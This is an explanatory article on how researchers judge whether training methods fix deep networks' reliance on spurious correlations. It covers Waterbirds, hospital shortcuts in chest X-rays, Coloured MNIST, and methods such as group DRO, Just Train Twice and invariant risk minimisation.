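# How researchers test whether a method fixes a known failure of deep learning, such as reliance on spurious correlations

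## What it means to say that a method fixes a failure

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. A network that sorts animal photographs contains millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them gradually until the network's answers match the labels people gave the pictures. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has produced very accurate classifiers. It has also produced classifiers that make errors researchers can describe and reproduce, such as classifying an animal by the landscape behind it or treating the word "never" as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. A repeatable error of this sort is called a failure mode. Researchers have published many training methods as fixes (also "mitigation methods") for failure modes, most often for reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that help with the training data but may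 not help elsewhere. The usual evidence for a fix is a higher score on a test built to expose the failure. The strength of that evidence depends on the test, the method used for comparison and the information each method had.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of this research uses Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The bird is the core feature, which is the property the answer should depend on. The background is a spurious feature, which means that it predicts the label in the training data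 but may not do so elsewhere. It predicts the training labels very well because 95% of each kind of bird was placed on the matching background.

Label and background together divide the pictures into four groups. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the size of each in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
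|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The four numbers add up to the 4,795 training images that Sagawa and colleagues report, and the size of the smallest group also matches theirs. The table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) has the same numbers but appears to swap the two kinds of bird, so that waterbirds outnumber landbirds by three to one.

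Suppose a rule ignores the bird and answers "landbird" for any forest background and "waterbird" for any water background. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240, which are the two minority groups. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature in this way is a shortcut. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds on each background, so the same rule is right half the time, no better than random guessing.

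Ordinary training gives a network little reason to avoid the shortcut. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it looks for the settings θ that make the average error over all n training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ its label. Every picture has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the sum. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues illustrate what follows with an artificial problem in which the core feature alone would separate the two classes almost perfectly. They add a spurious feature that agrees with the label most of the time and is easier to learn, along with 1,200 features of pure noise. ERM settles on the spurious feature for the majority of examples and uses the noise to memorise the exceptions. It never needs the core feature much, although the core feature was there all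 along.

Something similar seems to happen on Waterbirds. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM for 300 passes through the data, it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, was 60.0%. (The average weights each group by its share of the training data, because the evenly split test set would otherwise lower it.) So the network had learned a good deal about birds but still relied on the background. After only one pass, it had scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the pure background rule would get.

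The change from matched to evenly split backgrounds is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from it. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy often have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. The shift in Waterbirds is unusually mild because all four groups occur in training and only their proportions change. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a harder problem, domain generalisation, in which a model is trained on data from several sources and must then do well on a source that was absent from its training data.

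A test set with the same proportions as the training set can hide a failure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position, and all three rules give the same answers on similar pictures. The trained network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved. Nothing in the training data showed that position was the wrong rule. People know that shape is the right one because they know the purpose of the task, so whether a network has failed always depends on what someone intended it to do.

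### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of failure in a medical task. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

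Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans together reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that used only the name of the hospital scored 0.861 on the same mixed test. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

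The researchers trained a second network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Heatmaps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most regions of a typical scan were enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have helped much. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also separate emergency-department scans from inpatient ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates.

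These results show that a network can identify the hospital from a scan, but not that the pneumonia network did so. Later accounts, including that of Geirhos and colleagues, tend to conflate the pneumonia network with the one trained to identify the hospital. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues drew training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on scans from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

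The screening task was a simulation, and no patient was harmed. Zech and colleagues warn that doctors could trust such a system because it scored well on data from the hospitals where it was trained. The problem persists. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts and hospital workflows among the likely sources of shortcuts, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of source.

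### "Spurious", "non-causal" and "brittle"

One could say that the pneumonia network used a spurious correlation, that it used a non-causal one, or that it was brittle under distribution shift. Papers often treat these as the same problem, and for the X-rays they more or less coincide, but in general a network can have some of these faults without the others.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one in which neither thing causes the other, and the two go together by chance or because a third thing causes both. The term seldom has this meaning in machine learning papers. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, classified 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 of them, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The most common meaning, found in 44% of the papers, was a correlation that fails to carry over to new data. The term also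 referred to correlations that were irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or unlike anything a person would use (18%), and some papers combined several of these meanings. The meaning can change within a page. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, opens with the statistical sense and then gives a formal definition that leaves out cause.

A correlation can be reliable without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Bright nights don't cause tides, but a model that predicted the tides from them would continue to do fairly well. Relying on a stable correlation can still be a problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect drains instead. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits common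 medical practice in this way may even generalise well between hospitals, yet be of little use because the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a drain yet. Testing on untreated patients would reveal this fault even if testing at a new hospital did not.

A classifier can also fail without relying on a spurious correlation. One that identifies birds by the colour of their plumage may fail on pencil sketches, even though the colour is a real feature of the bird. Calling a classifier "brittle" is therefore meaningful only if one names the shift. Bell and Wang argue that no correlation holds under every conceivable change in the data, so requiring robustness to all changes would make every correlation spurious. They find that papers rarely specify which changes they mean.

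In Waterbirds the three descriptions agree because the makers built the dataset that way. The background has no influence on the label, is irrelevant to the stated task, and loses its link to the label in the test set. The example is clean but perhaps slightly misleading, since real ducks do spend their time on water and the background is useful evidence to a birdwatcher. The choice of description also affects what counts as a fix. Worst-group accuracy directly measures the failure if it is a loss of accuracy when the proportions change. But if the failure is that the network *uses* the background, poor worst-group accuracy is only a symptom, and a method might improve it while the network still uses the background.

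### Six premises

In the original result on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO, an existing training method that minimises the error on the worst group, with stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They compared it with standard training (ERM), which minimises the average error. After a search over training settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM and 91.4% with group DRO, while average accuracy was 97.0% with ERM and 93.5% with group DRO. The claim "group DRO fixes reliance on the background" goes beyond these measurements. Like any claim of the form "method M fixes failure F", it rests on six premises.

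1. The test exposes the failure. This premise concerns the validity of the benchmark, the degree to which it measures what its name says it measures. It fails if a model can have F and still score well, as the background rule does on any test set with 95% matched backgrounds, and there is reason for doubt when two benchmarks for the same failure disagree about which fix is best.

2. The researchers tuned the comparison model as well as they tuned M. It fails if the "ordinary" model is weaker than ordinary training can make it: Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, after trying 50 combinations of settings, got 85.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds from plain ERM.

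3. The comparison takes account of any extra information that M used. Such information may be group labels, the annotations that say which group each example belongs to, or it may enter through model selection, the choice of settings and of a final model by their score on held-out validation data. The premise fails if M owes its score to something a real user would lack, the extreme case being oracle selection, which uses data from the test distribution itself.

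4. The gain comes from the cause that M claims. It fails if some simpler ingredient does the work, as when LaBonte and colleagues took a fix that retrains a network's last layer on equal-sized groups and found that equalising only the classes gave 94% of its worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets. One way to check the claimed cause is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations to see what information they hold.

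5. Reliance on other spurious features did not grow. It fails if the model swaps one shortcut for another: on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two planted shortcuts, *ExMap* (2024) reports that retraining against the background cut the accuracy lost to unusual backgrounds from 8.2 points to 0.3, while the loss from unusual objects beside the car rose from 14.2 points to 29.2.

6. The result carries over to the models and data now in use. It fails if large models trained on far broader data do not have F, or have it in a form that M does not reach, and fewer than 5,000 pasted birds cannot settle that.

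Some false premises weaken the claim more than others. If a method turns out to need group labels, a hospital that already records which scanner took each image can still use it. If the method works for some reason other than the stated one, the gain on the original dataset is still real, but the explanation no longer gives grounds to expect a gain on another dataset. A badly tuned comparison model is more serious, because the method may not have produced a gain.

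## How the main fixes are meant to work

Every fix for a shortcut assumes a reason why ordinary training (ERM) produces one. The training data may contain too few exceptions to the shortcut, or the network may have learned the core feature but give it too little weight. Researchers can test some of these assumptions with algebra before training a network. If the best solution to a method's own objective still uses the spurious feature, the method can fail, though algebra is much less useful for predicting how often it fails in practice.

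### Balancing the data

The simplest fixes change how often a network trains on each kind of example. In subsampling, the researcher discards examples at random before training until every group is the size of the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from the small groups more often, so that each batch contains the groups in equal numbers on average. Both methods can also balance classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels. On Waterbirds, group subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 images, 56 from each of the four groups.

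The artificial problem in which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues saw ERM memorise the exceptions also shows why fewer data can give a better classifier. The label y is −1 or +1, and each input consists of 1,202 numbers:

x = (4 × spurious, 1 × core, 20 × noise)

The core number is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the label, y, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The spurious number has the same standard deviation but is centred on an attribute whose correlation with y is 0.8, so the attribute matches y nine times in ten. The other 1,200 numbers are noise centred on zero.

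The multipliers determine what a network learns first. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input and how well that input predicts the label. The input's size counts a second time when the weight multiplies it. At the start, the spurious number therefore gains influence over the answer about 13 times as fast as the core number (4 × 4 × 0.8 = 12.8). The network soon gets most examples right by using the spurious number, and nearly all the remaining error comes from the one in ten where that number points to the wrong label.

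ERM could correct those exceptions with the core feature, but it can do so more quickly with the noise. The noise part of an example has a length of about 20 × 0.15 × √1,200 ≈ 104, and the noise parts of two different examples are nearly perpendicular. A small change in the weights along one example's noise therefore flips the answer on that example and hardly affects the rest. With enough such changes, the network gets every training example right. A new exception has different noise, so the network relies on the spurious feature and gets it wrong.

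Subsampling makes the four groups equal in size, so the spurious feature agrees with the label exactly half the time and only the core feature helps with examples in general. Reweighting has the same effect early on, but it solves the toy problem only if the researcher stops training in time. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without regularisation is known to end up at the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on the positions of the nearest examples but not on their weights, so reweighting leads back to ERM's solution if training goes on long enough. Subsampling can move the boundary because it deletes some of the examples near it. The proof covers only linear models, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in deep networks. Across four benchmarks, weak regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy by 12 points for group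 reweighting and 1.5 points for group subsampling.

Class balancing looks weaker in theory because it can leave the spurious correlation intact. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, and discarding landbirds at random until the classes match leaves about 1,057 landbirds on land and 56 on water. The background still matches the bird's class in 95% of the training images. So if class balancing raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, it cannot do so by breaking the link between bird and background.

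### Group DRO

Balancing gives every group the same weight throughout training, even if some groups are much harder to learn than others. Group DRO (the letters stand for distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights as training proceeds, so as to minimise the error of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. The assumed cause of failure is that an average lets a network write off a small group. Sagawa and colleagues carry out the minimisation with a set of group weights q_g that add up to 1. Each training step goes as follows.

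1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's settings θ to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

If four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η is 0.1 and the network has a loss of 2 on a waterbird in a forest, the weight of that group rises to 0.29. After ten such examples, with no loss in the other groups, it would be 0.71. An earlier version of the method picked only the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found unstable. Their gradual rule is also guaranteed to shrink the error in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, but only if the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

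For convex losses, some set of fixed weights would give the same model as Group DRO, but finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which Group DRO finds a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

One can find a weakness in Group DRO's objective without an experiment. A large network can fit every training example, which brings both the average loss and the highest group loss close to zero and leaves Group DRO nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. After standard training, ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, Group DRO kept some advantage over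 ERM.

Strong regularisation closes the gap between training and test accuracy by preventing the model from fitting the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to ten thousand times its usual value. ERM then classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, while Group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test, so the researchers add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

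### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive. In a collection of online comments, someone would have to note every demographic group that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to find the exceptions without such labels. They train an ordinary network for a short time T and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E. They then train a second network on data in which each member of E appears λ times, which amounts to this objective:

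minimise over θ: λ × Σ loss (examples in E) + Σ loss (all other examples)

The method assumes that a network learns the easy spurious feature first, so its early errors are mostly examples that contradict that feature. Waterbirds fits this assumption, since ERM misclassified nearly all of the worst group after one pass through the data. But the method depends heavily on its two settings, λ and T. It reduces to ERM if λ = 1, or if T is so long that the first network fits every training example and leaves E empty. Mislabelled pictures also tend to end up in E, whatever features the network relies on. Liu and colleagues choose T and λ by worst-group error on a small validation set with group labels, so the method greatly reduces the group labelling needed but does not eliminate it.

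Two related methods raise the weight of difficult examples. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, using a modified loss that makes the first favour easy examples. Each example's weight in the second network's training is the first network's loss on it divided by the sum of both networks' losses on it. CVaR DRO (for "conditional value at risk") minimises the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest current loss. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, which is 1.2% on Waterbirds, this average is at least as high as the average loss of any group, so minimising it limits every group's loss even when the groups are unknown. CVaR DRO keeps changing which examples it selects during training, whereas Just Train Twice selects them once.

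### Retraining only the last layer

In an image classifier, all the layers except the last turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weights each feature and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues designed Deep Feature Reweighting on the assumption that, after training with ERM, the earlier layers extract the core feature and only the last layer's weights are wrong. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the procedure in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The researcher trains a network with ERM, takes a separate set of examples with group labels, subsamples it until the groups are equal in size, and retrains only the last layer on it. In the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data was enough. The method works less well if the balanced set comes from the training data, presumably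 because the network has already memorised those examples.

If the earlier layers' output contains no information about the core feature, no weighting of that output can recover it. Researchers have to test whether the information is there. The size of the smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. Delzer and Bender test fixes on collections of 1,000 images in which the smallest groups have eight training images each, so a balanced set can contain at most 32 images, eight from each of four groups.

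### Penalising the wrong evidence and editing the data

When a person can point to the spurious feature, a fix can act on it directly. In the Right for the Right Reasons method, someone marks the part of each image that should not matter, and training adds a penalty whenever that part contributes strongly to the model's answer. This suits a watermark in a corner but not a colour cast over a whole medical slide, because the cast covers the same pixels as the tissue.

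A family of methods known as ClArC, for Class Artifact Compensation, avoids that difficulty by working on the network's internal activations. The researcher first looks for a direction v in which the activations of images with the spurious feature differ from those of images without it. Both sets of images must come from the same class, or v would mix in the core feature. The variant RR-ClArC then continues training with the loss

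usual loss + λ × (∇f · v)²

where ∇f · v is the rate at which the output f changes as the activations move along v. Another variant, P-ClArC, replaces every image's component along v with the average for unaffected images, which sometimes makes further training unnecessary. Both variants assume that the core and spurious features point in clearly different directions. If v partly overlaps with the core feature, suppressing it also removes useful evidence.

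Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender helped to develop, changes the data instead, using counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a copy of an image with the smallest meaningful edit that changes the network's prediction. If a network relies on backgrounds, for instance, replacing the forest with a lake may be the smallest edit that changes its prediction from "landbird" to "waterbird".

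1. Train a network, the "student", in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, let an image generator produce a counterfactual.
3. Show the counterfactual to a "teacher" who knows the task, and ask which class it belongs to.
4. If the teacher still sees the original class, the edit changed only a spurious feature. Add the edited image to the training data under its original label.
5. If the teacher agrees that the class has changed, discard the image.
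6. Train the student on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

The landbird that now stands in front of a lake belongs to a minority group, so the added images tend to fill the groups with few examples. In theory, this gives CFKD an advantage when every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land. The two minority groups are then empty, so Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting have no minority examples to give more weight to. CFKD can create the missing examples if the generator can produce them.

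The method needs no group labels, but the teacher also gives it valuable information by judging what the core feature shows in thousands of new images. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but researchers often use an unbiased model instead to make large experiments practical. This assumes that someone already has the model CFKD is meant to produce. The method also takes much more work when there are many classes, because each counterfactual covers only one change of class.

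### Invariant risk minimisation

Most of these fixes require someone to identify the spurious feature, at least for tuning. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead uses information about which source, or environment, each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the task of telling cows from camels. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them, whereas the shape of a cow does not. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together and so lose this information.

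A small example with numbers shows how one might use it. Here X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. ERM on the pooled data therefore relies mostly on X₂ and will predict poorly in any environment where something else determines X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both environments, so looking for weights that stay the same picks out X₁, the cause of Y.

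Arjovsky and colleagues generalise this idea to networks. Let Φ be the part of the network that computes features, w the classifier that uses them, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. Their objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments,
subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

Grass would break the condition, because the best weight for it differs between the two countries. The condition is hard to enforce, though, since checking any Φ means finding the best classifier for each environment separately. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

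minimise over Φ: Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope measures how quickly the error in an environment changes when all the network's outputs are multiplied by a number w and w moves slightly away from 1. If the slope is zero, no small rescaling of the outputs would lower the error in that environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary error, and with λ = 0 the method is ERM.

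Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to new ones if everything is linear and the environments are diverse enough. The theorem requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that Φ retains. With 100 inputs and 10 features, that is 100 environments. They call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They also say they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks.

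### When IRM finds the wrong features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the solution to IRM's objective is the one its designers wanted. They assume that each example has a label of −1 or +1 and two sets of features, both normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. The mean of the invariant features is the same in every environment, while the mean and variance of the environmental features depend on the environment. The network receives a mixture of the two sets that it could in principle separate. They also assume unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part.

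When the mixture and the features are linear, IRM recovers the invariant features if there are more training environments than environmental features. With the same number or fewer, the best solution to its objective relies partly on environmental features.

The best weight for a normally distributed feature depends only on the ratio of the feature's mean to its variance. If a combination of environmental features has the same ratio in every training environment, one classifier is optimal for that combination in all of them, and IRM's condition holds. Each training environment adds one equation and the combination has d unknowns, so such a combination exists whenever there are at most d environments and their means are linearly independent. Including it lowers the training error because it helps to predict the label. A new environment adds another equation, which the combination need not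 satisfy.

Researchers can rarely get the required number of environments. Zech and colleagues, for example, gathered chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Under these assumptions, three environments would be enough only if the systems' images differed in at most two features.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a bad solution. Their network uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data and all the features for everything else. This barely affects the penalty, because so few training examples fall in the second region. With 100 environmental features and one choice of boundary between the regions, fewer than 4 in a million do. In an environment far from the training ones, the network behaves just as ERM would. If the spurious link is reversed there, it can be wrong nearly all the time. This result is weaker than the linear one because,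 although a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, training might not find it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that this construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that a network can in effect identify which one it is in. But they also cite work by Ahuja and colleagues according to which IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially, so their point defends IRM only in those settings. Kamath and colleagues also prove a more favourable result: if there are finitely many possible inputs, the environments vary smoothly in a certain sense and w may be any function, then almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor. The need for many environments therefore comes partly from restricting w to linear functions, and not from the idea of invariance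 itself.

But IRMv1 has that restriction, and Kamath and colleagues show what effect it can have in a very simple problem. They based the problem on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in misleading colours on which Arjovsky and colleagues had tested IRM. The label Y is −1 or +1, and the input consists of a "digit" bit and a "colour" bit, each equal to Y except for random flips. The digit bit's flip rate is the same in every environment, while the colour bit's varies. With a 25% flip rate for the digit and rates of 10% and 20% for colour, which match the original test, both full IRM and the restricted version find the right predictor and ignore colour.

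The outcome changes if the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives each predictor's squared error (halved, by convention), including in a test environment where the colour is wrong 90% of the time. The restricted version is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows.

| Method | Training, 20% colour flips | Training, 25% colour flips | Test, 90% colour flips |
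|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Restricted IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Restricted IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and a larger λ makes this worse, because of the form of the penalty. When the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, the best output is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so no predictor that distinguishes this case can be invariant. Restricted IRM outputs 0.29, which is wrong for both environments. The penalty does not correct this because it only tests whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the error in either environment, and here it would not. Adding training environments does not help if their colour flip rates are all below 28%.

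The example is less damaging than it may look from the table. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in their confidence, so their accuracy is identical. The problem arises only when the digit flips less than about 15% of the time (or more than 85%). When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. Still, the two sides do not seem to disagree about the mathematics, since Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied an exact analysis of when such counterexamples occur.

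Full IRM would avoid this failure, but nobody had a practical algorithm for it. Also, when several predictors are invariant, IRM picks the one with the lowest training error, even if it does worse elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues describe a case in which one invariant predictor has an error of 0.47 in every environment, while another has a lower error in the training environments and a higher error in others. IRM chooses the second. Small sampling errors can also rule out every useful predictor. When the researchers shifted the flip rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, only a predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the restricted condition exactly. IRMv1 tolerates such errors if λ is moderate, but there was no principled way to choose λ.

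Researchers have proposed many variants of IRM. Some penalise differences in error between environments, a stricter requirement than IRM's. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to these variants. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) recasts the constrained problem as a game, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) goes beyond the linear models that the original guarantee covers. Later versions combine IRM with Bayesian methods, with Pareto optimisation (a way of trading off competing objectives) or with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the features can retain about the input. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to unlabelled data. A variant may well avoid one of the failures above, but its name is not evidence that it does. If any version of IRM raises a score with only two or three environments, separate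 evidence is needed to show that it did so by finding the invariant features.

### What each fix needs to know

The table lists the information each fix requires beyond class labels. The validation column assumes that researchers choose settings by worst-group accuracy where they can. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues stress that choosing settings this way requires group labels, even for methods that train without them.

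| Fix | In training | In validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, class balancing | Nothing | Group labels |
| Group balancing | Group labels for all examples | Group labels |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all examples | Group labels |
| Just Train Twice | Nothing | Group labels |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Group labels for the balanced set | Group labels |
| Right for the Right Reasons | Marks on the irrelevant part of each image | Group labels |
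| ClArC | Labels for the spurious feature on a sample of images | Group labels |
| CFKD | A teacher's verdict on each edited image | The share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class |
| IRM | The environment of each example | Data from known environments; no settled rule for choosing λ |

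## Tests with a planted spurious feature

Researchers can be surest which rule a model should learn when they build the data themselves. In a controlled test, they plant a spurious feature in the training data, choose how often it matches the label, and then change that rate in the test data. They can calculate beforehand what the intended rule and the shortcut would each score. Waterbirds is one such test, but its photographs are too complicated for anyone to calculate the best possible score, whereas Coloured MNIST is simple enough to work through by hand.

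### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, and processed each image as follows.

1. Give the image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label.
3. Choose the colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then swap it with a probability of 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

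The digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious one. The table shows how often each would give the right label.

| Rule | Training, 10% swapped | Training, 20% swapped | Test, 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |

A model that reads every digit correctly still gets every flipped label wrong, so the digit rule cannot exceed 75% accuracy in any environment. If the training environments are equally large, the colour rule averages 85% accuracy in training but falls to 10% in the test, far below random guessing.

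In Coloured MNIST, using both digit and colour predicts the training labels no better than using colour alone. The two features point to different labels in 32.5% of the training images, and the colour is right in 65% of those, so a network that always follows the colour has learned the most accurate rule for its training data. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird always determines the label, and the background agrees with it only 95% of the time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats a core feature that perfectly predicts the label as one of the most canonical cases, so Coloured MNIST is somewhat unusual.

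The difference between 90% and 80% is the only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable. IRM can use this difference because it is given each image's environment, while ERM on the pooled images cannot. The test therefore somewhat unfairly favours methods that look for differences between environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes the size of this difference adjustable.

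Arjovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary network on greyscale versions of the images, and it scored 73.0% in the test environment. The intended rule is therefore learnable, so a much lower score needs some other explanation. A score well above the 75% ceiling would be suspicious, because a model could only reach it by reversing the relationship between colour and label seen in training, and nothing in the training data supports doing that.

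Kamath and colleagues also swapped the roles of the two features, making colour reliable and the digit spurious, with the same flip rates. The two versions are statistically identical, but the failure they had predicted for IRMv1 was easier to see in the swapped version. The way a network processes colours and shapes must therefore affect the result too. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) instead varies why colour and label are linked. The colour depends on the label in the original version, but in the new versions the link can come from a hidden common cause or from how images are selected.

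### What the experimenter can vary

Researchers can vary the strength of the correlation. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures it as the share of examples on which the shortcut and the correct rule give the same answer. With two classes, a share of 1 means a complete spurious correlation and 0.5 means none.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the strength of the spurious correlation and the complexity of the spurious feature separately. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label is the product of ten of these numbers (the core feature), and the spurious feature is the product of four others. Products of more numbers are harder for a network to learn, so the researchers can set each feature's complexity by choosing how many numbers to multiply. The strength of the correlation made little difference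 up to a threshold, after which the time needed to learn the core feature rose sharply. Spurious features simpler than the core feature also delayed learning it, and even one almost as complex caused some delay.

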